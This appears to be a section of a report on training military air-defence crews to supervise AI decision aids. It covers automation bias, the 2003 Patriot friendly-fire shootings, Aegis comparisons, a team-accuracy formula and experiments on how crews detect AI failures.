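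**Teamwork** includes watching colleagues' work and helping when they have too much to do. Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *There's no "I" in HAT* that people can monitor an AI agent too much as well as too little, because every check takes time from something else. Helping also becomes more complicated, because an alert that adaptive automation has taken over a task would add to the operator's load. Shively and colleagues suggest that the operator could make the change by voice or with a button or dial. This would keep the operator informed, but an overloaded operator would have to remember to do it.

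For **leadership**, the main change is that the leader has to know the abilities of one more team member. A good captain supervises a novice more closely than an experienced first officer. The cell's AI could be excellent with fast missiles and poor with slow aircraft, so the commander would have to supervise it more closely on some tasks than on others. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) recommend treating time as a basic part of the plan for human-agent teamwork, as well as a constraint on it. For example, a commander could decide before the watch how little time must be left for the crew to skip the list check. These are guidelines, and no experiment here shows that better leadership improves a crew's work with AI.

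**Workload** can rise or fall. Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*, a paper from a US Navy training centre, note that too little work can harm performance as well as too much. Workload and stress scores were lower in the drone experiment, but its short missions on a computer were very different from the minutes after a gun battle. Simulated combat had not prepared the Vincennes crew for those conditions either.

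### Challenging the machine and speaking up

A junior operator who would readily correct the software's ranked list of tracks may hesitate once the commander has accepted the top track, because disputing the list then also means disagreeing with the commander. Training has to include scenarios in which a senior person has already accepted the software's ranking.

Crews also need to practice the reverse case, in which the identification officer says that a track is a civilian flight but the AI keeps it at the top of the list. The weapons controller, who has no stake in either view, could ask the officer which flight plan matches the track and ask the data-link operator what data the score uses. It can also be right to argue for the AI's ranking, because the officer may have matched the track with the wrong flight plan.

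An airline crew technique called "verbalize, verify, monitor" would help. A pilot who wants to change the autopilot's mode says so, makes sure the other pilot is paying attention, and makes the change. Both then watch the result. In the cell, the identification officer might say "entering track 12 as civilian, flight plan fits". A colleague confirms the track number, the officer enters the identity, and both check that the track moves down the list. The announcement also tells the rest of the room why the order has changed. Without it, three people would see a track drop and might think the AI had detected something.

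Crew members need the same habit for what the software does by itself. If the AI selects a launcher and the weapons controller accepts it, the controller should say that the choice came from the software. Otherwise colleagues may think that a person has already checked it. The software's interventions also need limits. Shively and colleagues describe a program that proposes a new route every time the wind shifts slightly, and suggest a working agreement that allows a proposal only when the difference in risk or cost is large enough.

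### New skills and old skills in a new form

Anania and colleagues expect crews to need some new skills and some existing skills to work differently. They group the changes under communication, trust and workload. Much of CRM's teaching on communication should carry over, but crews will also have to learn where the software displays its information, which mode it is in and what it can do. Of the three, trust in automation most clearly has no counterpart in a human crew, since operators have to keep adjusting their trust as they monitor the software's answers.

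Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, similarly think that the skills for working with machines will be close to those for working with people, but not identical. Team members still need to know who does what, agree on how to communicate and understand each role, but now the machine is included. A newer difficulty is that people expect a machine to behave like a person. Dubrow and Orvis describe a passenger in a self-driving car who sees a truck swaying in the wind and grabs the wheel because the car shows no sign of having noticed. The car may in fact be avoiding another obstacle that the passenger has missed. They propose training people in perspective taking, which means deliberately trying to see a situation from another's point of view. Courses for multicultural teams already teach this skill.

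Dubrow and Orvis also separate skills that people can learn from traits that an organisation can only select for. Adaptability, tolerance for ambiguity and general willingness to trust fall into both groups, while agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience are for selection only. Some of this advice looks doubtful for a weapons crew. Dubrow and Orvis favour agreeable people partly because such people may accept an AI's suggestions without fully understanding them, which the cell's list check is meant to prevent. They present their list of skills and traits as hypotheses for research to test.

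The paper by Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues arranges the skills by how much responsibility the AI has and how complex the team's work is, but its text and summary table don't entirely agree. In the text, monitoring matters most when the agent has more autonomy or riskier tasks, but the table lists it under complex teams and tasks. For adaptability, the two are reversed. These papers are too unsettled to serve as a syllabus, but an armed force could reasonably use them to decide what to discuss with its instructors.

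### Training experiments

The National Academies cite research showing that team training improves performance, but there is much less evidence for crews that include an AI. The most informative experiment, *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021), used the simulated aircraft with a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. Sixty people aged 18 to 33 formed 30 crews. A researcher following a script played the pilot, which the participants believed was a computer program.

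Ten crews received each kind of training, which consisted of a half-hour slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission:

- Control training taught the basic tasks.
- Coordination training added slides on what information each member had. During practice, the pilot waited only 20 seconds instead of 60 before sending information or asking for what was missing.
- Calibration training warned people that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During practice the pilot responded late, and a researcher told them to send the message again.

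Each crew then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures from the second mission onwards. Some were pilot failures, such as misunderstanding messages or flying to an enemy position while reporting the correct course. Others were equipment failures, such as the loss of the link from the photographer to the pilot.

The effect size in this table is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the remaining variation associated with the difference in training. The researchers counted 0.06 as a medium effect.

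| Outcome | Coordination training, compared with control | Calibration training, compared with control | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot failures overcome | More | No clear gain | Not reported |
| Equipment failures overcome | No clear gain | No clear gain | Not reported |
| Information pushed for each request | More | No clear difference | About 0.24, calculated from the test result |
| Target efficiency | Better | No clear difference | About 0.01 |
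| "I trusted the pilot", after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher | 0.35 for the difference in change over time |

Coordination training had a large effect on how crews shared information and a very small one on how efficiently they handled targets. The paper reports the effect on target efficiency as 0.07 in one place and 0.01 in another, and its test results match the smaller figure. A single practice mission with a prompt teammate apparently changed the crew's habits for the next five missions, which is encouraging because such training takes little time.

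The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with pilot failures, but neither happened. Because the improvement with pilot failures was unexpected and each group had ten crews, the result needs repeating. Johnson and colleagues suggest that equipment failures required crews to find new routes for their messages, while the training had only made the usual route faster.

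The result for calibration training is also ambiguous. Trust held steady although the pilot kept failing, which may mean that people had learned what to expect or that they had become used to failure. The groups did not differ significantly on a longer trust questionnaire. The crews also could not do much with a better judgement of the pilot, because nobody else could fly the aircraft.

Cohen and Imada (2005), in *Agent-Based Training of Distributed Command and Control Teams*, compared three groups of 20 four-person teams on a simulation of airborne command and control. Each team trained for about eight hours with human partners, software partners or no partners. Practice with software gave about the same substantial advantage as practice with people. Software can therefore stand in for a missing colleague during training, which is useful to a unit that can rarely assemble everyone. The result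 doesn't show that people learned how to supervise an AI.

Two later papers compared guided practice, in which instructors show people early on how to use the AI's help, with practice at the learner's own pace. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports two pilot studies in which guidance led to much more robust teamwork but no better performance on a design task. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same benefit for teamwork on a logistics task, where the guided teams also tended to score higher. Johnson's crews similarly showed a clear change in teamwork and a smaller or uncertain change in results. An evaluator who scores only communication could easily overestimate what a course has achieved.

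*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026), published in March in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, investigates whether people can efficiently learn the skills of human-agent teamwork and so collaborate better. *Robots in the moral loop* shows that longer studies with military participants are also possible. In that study, 62 cadets worked on command-and-control tasks for three months with a human or a robot adviser. Both advisers gave the same functional support, so the design separates the effect of having a robot from the effect of having help. Three months is long enough for habits to form, unlike the seven-hour session in Johnson's experiment.

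### Training for Patriot operators

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system already supervise automation that can engage targets. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. Incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank (6.9), followed by failure to combine critical information (5.6) and poor understanding of one's own role in the tactical situation (5.1).

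Automation bias ranked second to last, at 3.0, even though Patriot batteries had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Opinions varied widely, and the warrant officers who specialise in the system worried about it more than others did. The researchers suspect that people who know the system better are more aware of this danger, but the groups were too small for a statistical test. If the researchers are right, the crew members most exposed to automation bias may be the least likely to ask for training against it, so armed forces should not base courses only on what operators request.

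Drzymala and colleagues drew on interviews, observations and earlier research to identify six key skills (CRM, decision-making, interpretation, situational awareness, system operation and vigilance) and proposed seven training interventions to develop them. The list sensibly mixes technical and non-technical skills, since a crew member who does not know how a setting changes the system's behaviour can contribute little when a colleague asks whether its recommendation makes sense. The proposal is based on expert opinion rather than a comparison of trained and untrained crews.

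### Where training cannot repair the design

Anania and colleagues expect armed forces to use training to correct design limitations, because developers often build unmanned systems before anyone fully understands how forces will use them. By the time crews discover these limitations, it is easier to arrange a new course than to get new software.

Training cannot fix some faults in a system. Anania and colleagues cite research in which automation below about 70 per cent reliability could make operators perform worse than they would without it. Training may teach a crew to ignore such a system, but then the system has no purpose. Training is also less effective when the software doesn't show why it acted, because instructors who don't know the reason cannot tell the crew what they should have noticed. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* states that developers find it difficult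 to give machines the advanced abilities that teamwork requires. Teaching people to ask better questions therefore helps only as far as the software can answer them.

The Patriot interviews contain two more examples. One of the eight problems was "double-hatting", in which one operator has to manage the system's settings and control its fire. Practice may make that person faster, but a second operator or simpler controls would remove the conflict. Several soldiers wished for better memories because they had to read and retain so much material to stay current. Shorter manuals with good search might help them more than memory training.

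In the invented cell, the data feed has no field for the airfield where an aircraft took off. Instructors could train every data-link operator to mention it, but they would have to repeat the lesson for each new operator, and somebody would still forget during a mass attack. If the developers added the field, the AI could use the information in its ranking, and the operator could concentrate on facts that nobody had thought to include in the feed.

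## When crews rely on the AI too much or too little

Even with a better data feed, the cell's crew has to keep deciding whether to follow the ranked list. It may accept the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias, or it may reject output that is correct. A crew has calibrated trust when its trust matches the machine's reliability in the situation at hand. Such a crew might follow the list closely for fast missiles and hardly at all for slow aircraft, although the same software ranks both.

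Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. In the cell, the crew might overlook a dangerous track because the list ranks it sixth (omission), or the commander might fire at a friendly jet because the list ranks it first (commission). Omissions are probably harder for colleagues to catch because there is no order to read back or question.

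### What pushes a crew either way

Crews can rely too much on the AI when they are too busy to check it or have so little to do that they stop looking. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes a US Army general who described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, also writes that operators who trust the software too little may try to control each step themselves during an attack by many ballistic missiles and fall behind.

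Crews also tend to rely more on a system that has worked well. This is sensible up to a point, since a reliable machine needs less checking, but it becomes over-reliance if conditions change and the crew keeps trusting the system as much as before. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who began with a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other, possibly less capable ones. A bad experience can instead make a crew rely on the system too little. A crew that has seen a flock of birds at the top of the list may ignore the list when a missile is at the top.

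Reliance on AI also depends on how much people know about it. According to Kahn and colleagues, people who know nothing about a technology may fear and reject it, while people with a little familiarity can overestimate it. A crew halfway through its training may therefore be more prone to automation bias than it was on the first day.

A display encourages over-reliance when it shows a conclusion without the evidence, because the crew has nothing to check. Adding warnings does not reliably help. In 2016, the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to make such alerts more prominent, among other changes. Four months later, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

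Organisations influence how much people rely on software through what they reward and punish. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches because faulty accounting software showed money missing. The software was not AI, but the people who relied on it more readily believed that hundreds of branch operators were thieves than that the software was wrong. A military unit that grades crews on speed alone similarly encourages them to accept the machine's answer, while one that punishes every mistake made on the software's advice encourages them to ignore it.

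### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's software has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high risk of mistakes was acceptable for Safeguard because it would be used only once a nuclear war was under way. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft and classification is harder, so in the 1980s the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War crews needed it against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step.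 The mode's apparent success convinced the Army that it was safe, and the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

The first shooting happened on the night of 22 March 2003, when a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the track an electronic identification request and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

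The software had classified the aircraft correctly by its own criteria. These were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just the types Iraq was known to have. The British inquiry found several other contributory factors:

- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
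- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.
- The rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and the instructions to aircrew gave too little protection.

Automation bias therefore explains only part of what happened, because even a sceptical crew would have seen a missile symbol, received no identification reply and had a poor connection to anyone with better information.

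Accounts of the shooting differ on two details. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* reports that the batteries were in automatic mode, whereas the British report states that the crew launched the missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a decision time of under ten seconds, whereas the British report gives about a minute. A crew might be able to ask a neighbouring battery about the track in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The British account probably deserves more weight on both points because it comes from an inquiry into this one event that had access to witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

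After this shooting, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that it could not fire. In April, according to Hawley's later account, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant that they should prepare, but because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the missile's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

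The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different official finding, that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, people in more than one place wrongly accepted a track as a missile. But if Hawley is right, the launch came from a misunderstanding about the mode, and more distrust of the software's classifications might not have prevented it.

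The two shootings were among 11 engagements by US Patriot units, so 18 per cent of the engagements hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles. Breaking Defense calls the engagements "launches", but a crew can fire more than one missile at a target. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported soon after the engagements that US Central Command had not announced how many missiles it had fired.

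The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that eight of Patriot's nine engagements against missiles had succeeded and that the ninth probably had. It also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, or more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged. The board concluded that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

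After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to ask. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested in combat.

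### What the Army Research Laboratory found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. He was concerned about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team studied documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people and watched crews train and operate. Hawley's 2007 report traces the shootings to decisions made long before the war:

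1. Designers automated functions and left the crew whatever the software could not handle, without establishing whether people could do that work.
2. A series of operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers looked for technical fixes, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures.
3. After 1991 the Patriot community came to believe that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles.
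4. Training emphasised set routines, and examiners tested whether crews could carry them out. Crews who were good at the routines believed they were ready for combat.
5. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

By this account, the operators were biased towards the software because the Army had taught them to be, and telling them to pay more attention would have changed little. This explanation is plausible, but a case study of two shootings cannot measure how much each cause contributed. Hawley also had an earlier position to defend, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But he wrote it 11 years before the shootings, which makes it more persuasive than an explanation invented afterwards. An officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

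Hawley concludes more broadly that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. To control the system, an operator must be able to reject the machine's answer at the right moment, which requires information the machine has not used, enough knowledge to see that the answer is wrong, and time to act. An operator without these will approve whatever the machine proposes, so the system behaves as it would with nobody at the console, even though a person decides under the rules. A good crew can gradually end up in the same position by losing awareness and skill, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) also links to supervising automation.

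The British inquiry describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had neglected false alarms. They had met the Army's standard, which did not prepare them to disagree with the software. Missing information can have the same result as missing training. This crew did not receive an air picture, so even experts in their place would have had none to use.

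Even enough training may not make every automated system safe. Hawley writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because reliable supervision may be too much to expect of them. He still supports high automation against mass missile attacks. A crew that can only let the software run may be better there than one that slows it down.

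### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis combat system can also identify tracks and launch missiles without a person's input. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services chose to use similar automation in different ways.

| | Patriot, around 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the automation | Automatic mode is mostly all or nothing | Crews can switch on separate rules for querying, identifying and dropping tracks |
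| Usual practice | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, even when the software could do it |
| Attitude in training | Trust the system | Identification equipment may be faulty, and the crew is responsible |
| Friendly or civilian aircraft shot down | Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988; F/A-18F, 2024 |

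In the Vincennes error of 1988, the crew was wrong even though Aegis was right, the opposite of what happened in the Patriot shootings. A navy that favours human judgement can therefore still fail when its people are under great stress.

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from its own carrier group in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The aircrew survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, like those Houthi forces in Yemen had fired at the group. A navy statement quoted by Janes blamed too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is a navy term for crew members stepping in when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Air Force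 Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation found a pattern of failed equipment as well as rushed training.

This comparison supports the claim that automation does not determine how people use it, because two services wrote different rules for similar functions. It is much weaker evidence that the navy's approach causes fewer mistaken shootings. There are only two incidents on each side, and nobody has published how often each kind of crew faced a doubtful track. The systems also do different work. In Iraq, Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave little time for several people to discuss a track. Two people in a van ran a battery's engagements. Aegis ships have a larger team in one room and, in a carrier group, aircraft that can check a track visually.

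The navy's written guidance was also less cautious than the table suggests. The 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote tells crews to send aircraft to inspect a contact that gives no identification reply, or to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short. A ship's crew that followed this rule could also have shot down the Tornado.

Friendly fire also happens for reasons unrelated to automation, so it is harder to attribute differences in how often it happens to the way crews use their software. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December, and that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three US F-15Es in March. Neither event is evidence for or against a way of using automation until investigators establish what part automation played.

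The Army later added a fire coordination centre to the Patriot battalion, similar in concept to the combat information centre on a navy Aegis cruiser, and tested it with soldiers in 2006. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too common in the test. However, the test unit had not reached its training goals, so it is unclear whether the new centre had failed or the soldiers had not learned to use it.

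### The accuracy of the crew and the AI together

The effect of too much or too little reliance can be expressed in a formula. Let p be the AI's accuracy, d the chance that the crew corrects an error, and o the chance that it overturns a correct answer. The team is right when the AI is right and the crew leaves the answer alone, or when the AI is wrong and the crew corrects it:

Team accuracy = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)d

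The inputs in this table are invented. "Corrects" means that the crew replaces a wrong answer with the right one.

| Crew | AI accuracy (p) | Corrects errors (d) | Overturns correct answers (o) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95% | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Rarely catches errors | 95% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 93.6% |
| Catches most errors | 90% | 0.7 | 0.02 | 95.2% |
| Catches most errors, with the better AI | 95% | 0.7 | 0.02 | 96.6% |
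| Distrusts the AI | 95% | 0.7 | 0.10 | 89.0% |

An AI with 95 per cent accuracy gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. The crew that rarely catches errors corrects five of the 50 wrong answers but changes 19 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 936 right. The weaker AI gets 900 right. Its crew changes 18 of those to wrong answers but corrects 70 of the 100 errors. The total is then 952, so a buyer who compared only the accuracy of the two AIs would choose the one that gives the worse result.

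The first row describes Hawley's poorly trained crew. If people never correct or overturn the machine's answers, the team is exactly as accurate as the machine. The distrustful crew in the last row catches seven in ten errors, which would look excellent in a test made up only of errors, but it also rejects 95 correct answers in every 1,000.

The crew improves on the AI's accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it overturns right ones. This requires d to be greater than o × p ÷ (1 − p), where d is the share of the AI's errors that the crew catches, o is the share of the AI's correct answers that the crew overturns, and p is the AI's accuracy. Needless corrections therefore matter more as the AI gets better. If the crew overturns 2 per cent of correct answers, it must catch more than 18 per cent of the errors of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, and more than 38 per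 cent if the AI is right 95 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the crew cannot improve accuracy at all, because it would overturn almost two right answers in every 100 and could correct at most one wrong one.

In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) make the same comparison in words, using AIs at 95 and 90 per cent. Many designs assume that a person will fix the machine's errors, but the researchers say testers do not check this effectively and often overlook cases where people overrule a correct machine. They regard measuring this trade-off as an unsolved problem.

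The formula weights all mistakes equally, which is wrong for weapons. If the AI labels an airliner as hostile, correcting that one error may justify many needless delays. A crew might reasonably accept a higher o for decisions to fire than for decisions to keep watching. The three numbers also affect each other, because people check less when the machine is usually right. If a software update raises p from 90 to 95 per cent and d falls from 0.7 to 0.1 as a result, the team's accuracy drops from 95.2 to 93.6 per cent.

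### Cadets advised by a person or a robot

*Robots in the moral loop*, the three-month study published in November 2025, shows how far advice can sway people who say they distrust its source. Twenty-one military cadets had a human adviser and 41 had a robot. At the end of the study, they faced a fictional wartime dilemma with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians, with about four million deaths.

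Each cadet first chose alone. The adviser then recommended in writing the option with the fewest deaths overall. Ten of the 21 cadets with a human adviser (48 per cent) and 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser (49 per cent) changed their answers. Next, the same adviser recommended the opposite option, which minimised civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed the first time, 28 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answers.

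The cadets' explanations showed less trust than their choices did. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and others doubted that an algorithm could understand right and wrong. But the robot group changed its answers about as often as the human group. A commander who asks the cell's crew whether they trust the software may therefore learn little about how much it influences them.

The dilemma has no correct answer, so the study can measure influence but not over-reliance. Some cadets might have changed their minds without advice, and the study had no comparison group to check this. The two recommendations always came in the same order. The groups were so small that the results don't rule out a true difference of 25 percentage points between the human and robot advisers. The three months made the setting realistic, but the researchers tested the advice only at the end, so they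 could not tell whether working together had made it more persuasive.

### Testing the remedies

Explanations are the most common proposal for improving trust, and they help if they reveal something the crew can check. In the Tornado case, the system could have accurately explained that the track's flight profile matched an anti-radiation missile and that it had not replied to the identification request, but this would probably have made the crew more confident in the classification. A more useful explanation would have added that the criteria were not specific to Iraq's missiles and that some friendly aircraft could meet them. After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot trainees to query the system to confirm or refute its classification. Hawley welcomes this change but gives no measurements of its effect.

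The cadet study also suggests that users may adopt the reasons an AI gives them. Many of the cadets who followed the first recommendation repeated its argument that fewer people would die, and many later repeated the argument for protecting civilians. The researchers therefore recommend showing competing considerations at the same time. For the cell, the software could show the best reason for ranking a track first beside the best reason against it. The study did not test this remedy, because the cadets always received the two arguments separately.

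Confidence displays can mislead people even when the number is correct. Suppose software recognises every ballistic missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In a war with 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, it would produce about four false alarms. It would classify 99.99 per cent of the aircraft correctly, but only about 69 per cent of its missile alarms would be real. The crew needs the second figure, which changes with the amount of friendly traffic. A confidence score set at the factory cannot give that figure unless the software also accounts for what is flying that day.

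The Tornado case provides some evidence for a forced delay. According to the Ministry of Defence, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The delay would have helped by allowing time for new information to arrive. Without new information, a crew that waits ten seconds approves the same answer later. Waiting is also dangerous if the target really is an anti-radiation missile, because it would be heading for the crew's own radar.

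The F/A-18 shooting shows that a badly designed delay can fail completely. The standby setting was meant to give people a second look, but the order that ended it also allowed the system to launch automatically. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the later replacement, a setting called Weapon Safe that requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement. This removes the ambiguity about what "ready" means. The article gives no error rates from before and after the change, and giving consent can become a habit. The laboratory's team also found that the new design required more training.

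A second reader helps if that person has different information. According to the official finding reported by The Washington Post, operators in three places made the same mistake about the F/A-18, so adding people was not enough. The British inquiry into the Tornado case thought a better view of the wider air picture would likely have helped the crew recognise the aircraft as friendly. A second reader also needs the authority and confidence to interrupt, because the Gettysburg had plenty of colleagues on hand, but the navy found that forceful backup was lacking.

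For the invented cell, a neighbouring battery with its own radar would be a better second reader than a sixth person looking at the list. The data-link operator should ask what that battery's radar shows before mentioning the AI's ranking. If the operator asks whether the neighbours agree that track 12 is a missile, they may say yes after looking only at the shared track.

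## What happens when the AI fails, is cut off or is updated

A crew asks a neighbouring battery for a second opinion only if it suspects a fault, and some faults are much easier to suspect than others. In the invented cell, the ranking AI could stop working or produce a wrong list that looks normal. The crew could also lose its network link to the software, or an update could change how the software behaves. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that classifying such failures may not directly help prevent them but could help testers find hazards.

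| Event | First sign | Steps to recovery | Where the crew may get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stops | The list disappears or an alarm sounds | Announce it, return to the six old steps, rank the tracks aloud, restart the software | Nobody remembers the tracks that were far down the list |
| Wrong output that looks normal | A colleague's report does not fit the list | Dispute the ranking, check an independent source, find out whether the fault affects one track or all of them | Nobody notices, or the crew treats a lasting fault as a single slip |
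| The link is lost | The list stops changing | Hide the old list, work from local radar and voice reports, check the new list when the link returns | The crew mistakes a frozen list for a quiet sky |
| An update changes the AI's behaviour | Perhaps a notice before the watch, perhaps nothing | Compare the old and new versions, rewrite the affected steps, practise them | The crew looks for errors where the old version made them |

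The last column is partly conjecture, because experiments have tested only some of these events with crews.

A complete stop is the easiest failure to notice, but a crew can still misunderstand what it has lost. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots correctly took manual control, but the flight controls had also switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections, and the aircraft crashed. If the cell's list disappears, the software's warnings about missing data may disappear too, so the alarm should name every function that has stopped.

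A lost link is harder to notice if the last list stays on the screen. If the AI runs on a server at headquarters and the connection drops, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second will be 45 kilometres from its listed position after three minutes. The display should show the age of the list and remove it after perhaps ten seconds. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the primary role of human factors is to specify how an interface shows the automation's state and behaviour, including in cases where the automation works as designed but still contributes to an accident.

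### The third aircraft experiment

The Arizona State University researchers tested several kinds of failure in their third experiment with the simulated remotely piloted aircraft. As in the training experiment, two volunteers served as navigator and photographer while a trained experimenter posed as a software pilot. Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart.

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports 20 crews, while *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues) and *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) report 22. The researchers excluded two crews from one analysis, which probably explains the difference.

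The first mission had no failures. Each later mission had one display failure and one failure of the machine pilot, and the last also had a simulated cyber-attack.

| What failed | What happened | Time allowed | What solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer's display | Information about the current and next targets disappeared | 5 minutes | Colleagues sent the missing information |
| Pilot's display | Altitude and airspeed disappeared, sometimes with the distance and bearing to the target | 7 minutes | Colleagues sent the missing information |
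| Pilot's understanding | The pilot kept asking for the same information or used the wrong settings | 7 minutes | A colleague repeated the correct information until the pilot used it |
| Pilot's anticipation | The pilot left before the photographer had a good picture | 7 minutes | A colleague told the pilot to go back |
| Cyber-attack | The pilot flew towards enemy territory and gave false information about it | The last 10 minutes (Grimm) or 20 minutes (Lematta) | A crew member warned an intelligence contact |

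As the missions went on, crews overcame more display failures but fewer failures of the machine pilot, and they did badly against the attack. Meanwhile, their overall performance and target efficiency improved, and they volunteered more information. The overall score alone would not have shown that crews were getting worse at handling the machine pilot's failures.

In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues suggest three reasons why crews coped better with display failures than with failures of the AI pilot. Display failures were more obvious and prompted at least one person to contact the others. The pilot's odd behaviour took longer to recognise. People may also have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little, and so let the failure continue.

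Growing trust in the pilot could explain why the crews got worse at catching its failures, but so could the fixed order of the failures. In both missions 8 and 10, the pilot misread part of a message. If that failure was the hardest to spot, results would have fallen even if the crews were as alert as before. The attack came only once, at the end of the busiest mission, and the crew had to contact somebody outside the team. No crew had a pilot it knew to be human, so the experiment does not show whether people would have caught a human colleague's errors sooner.

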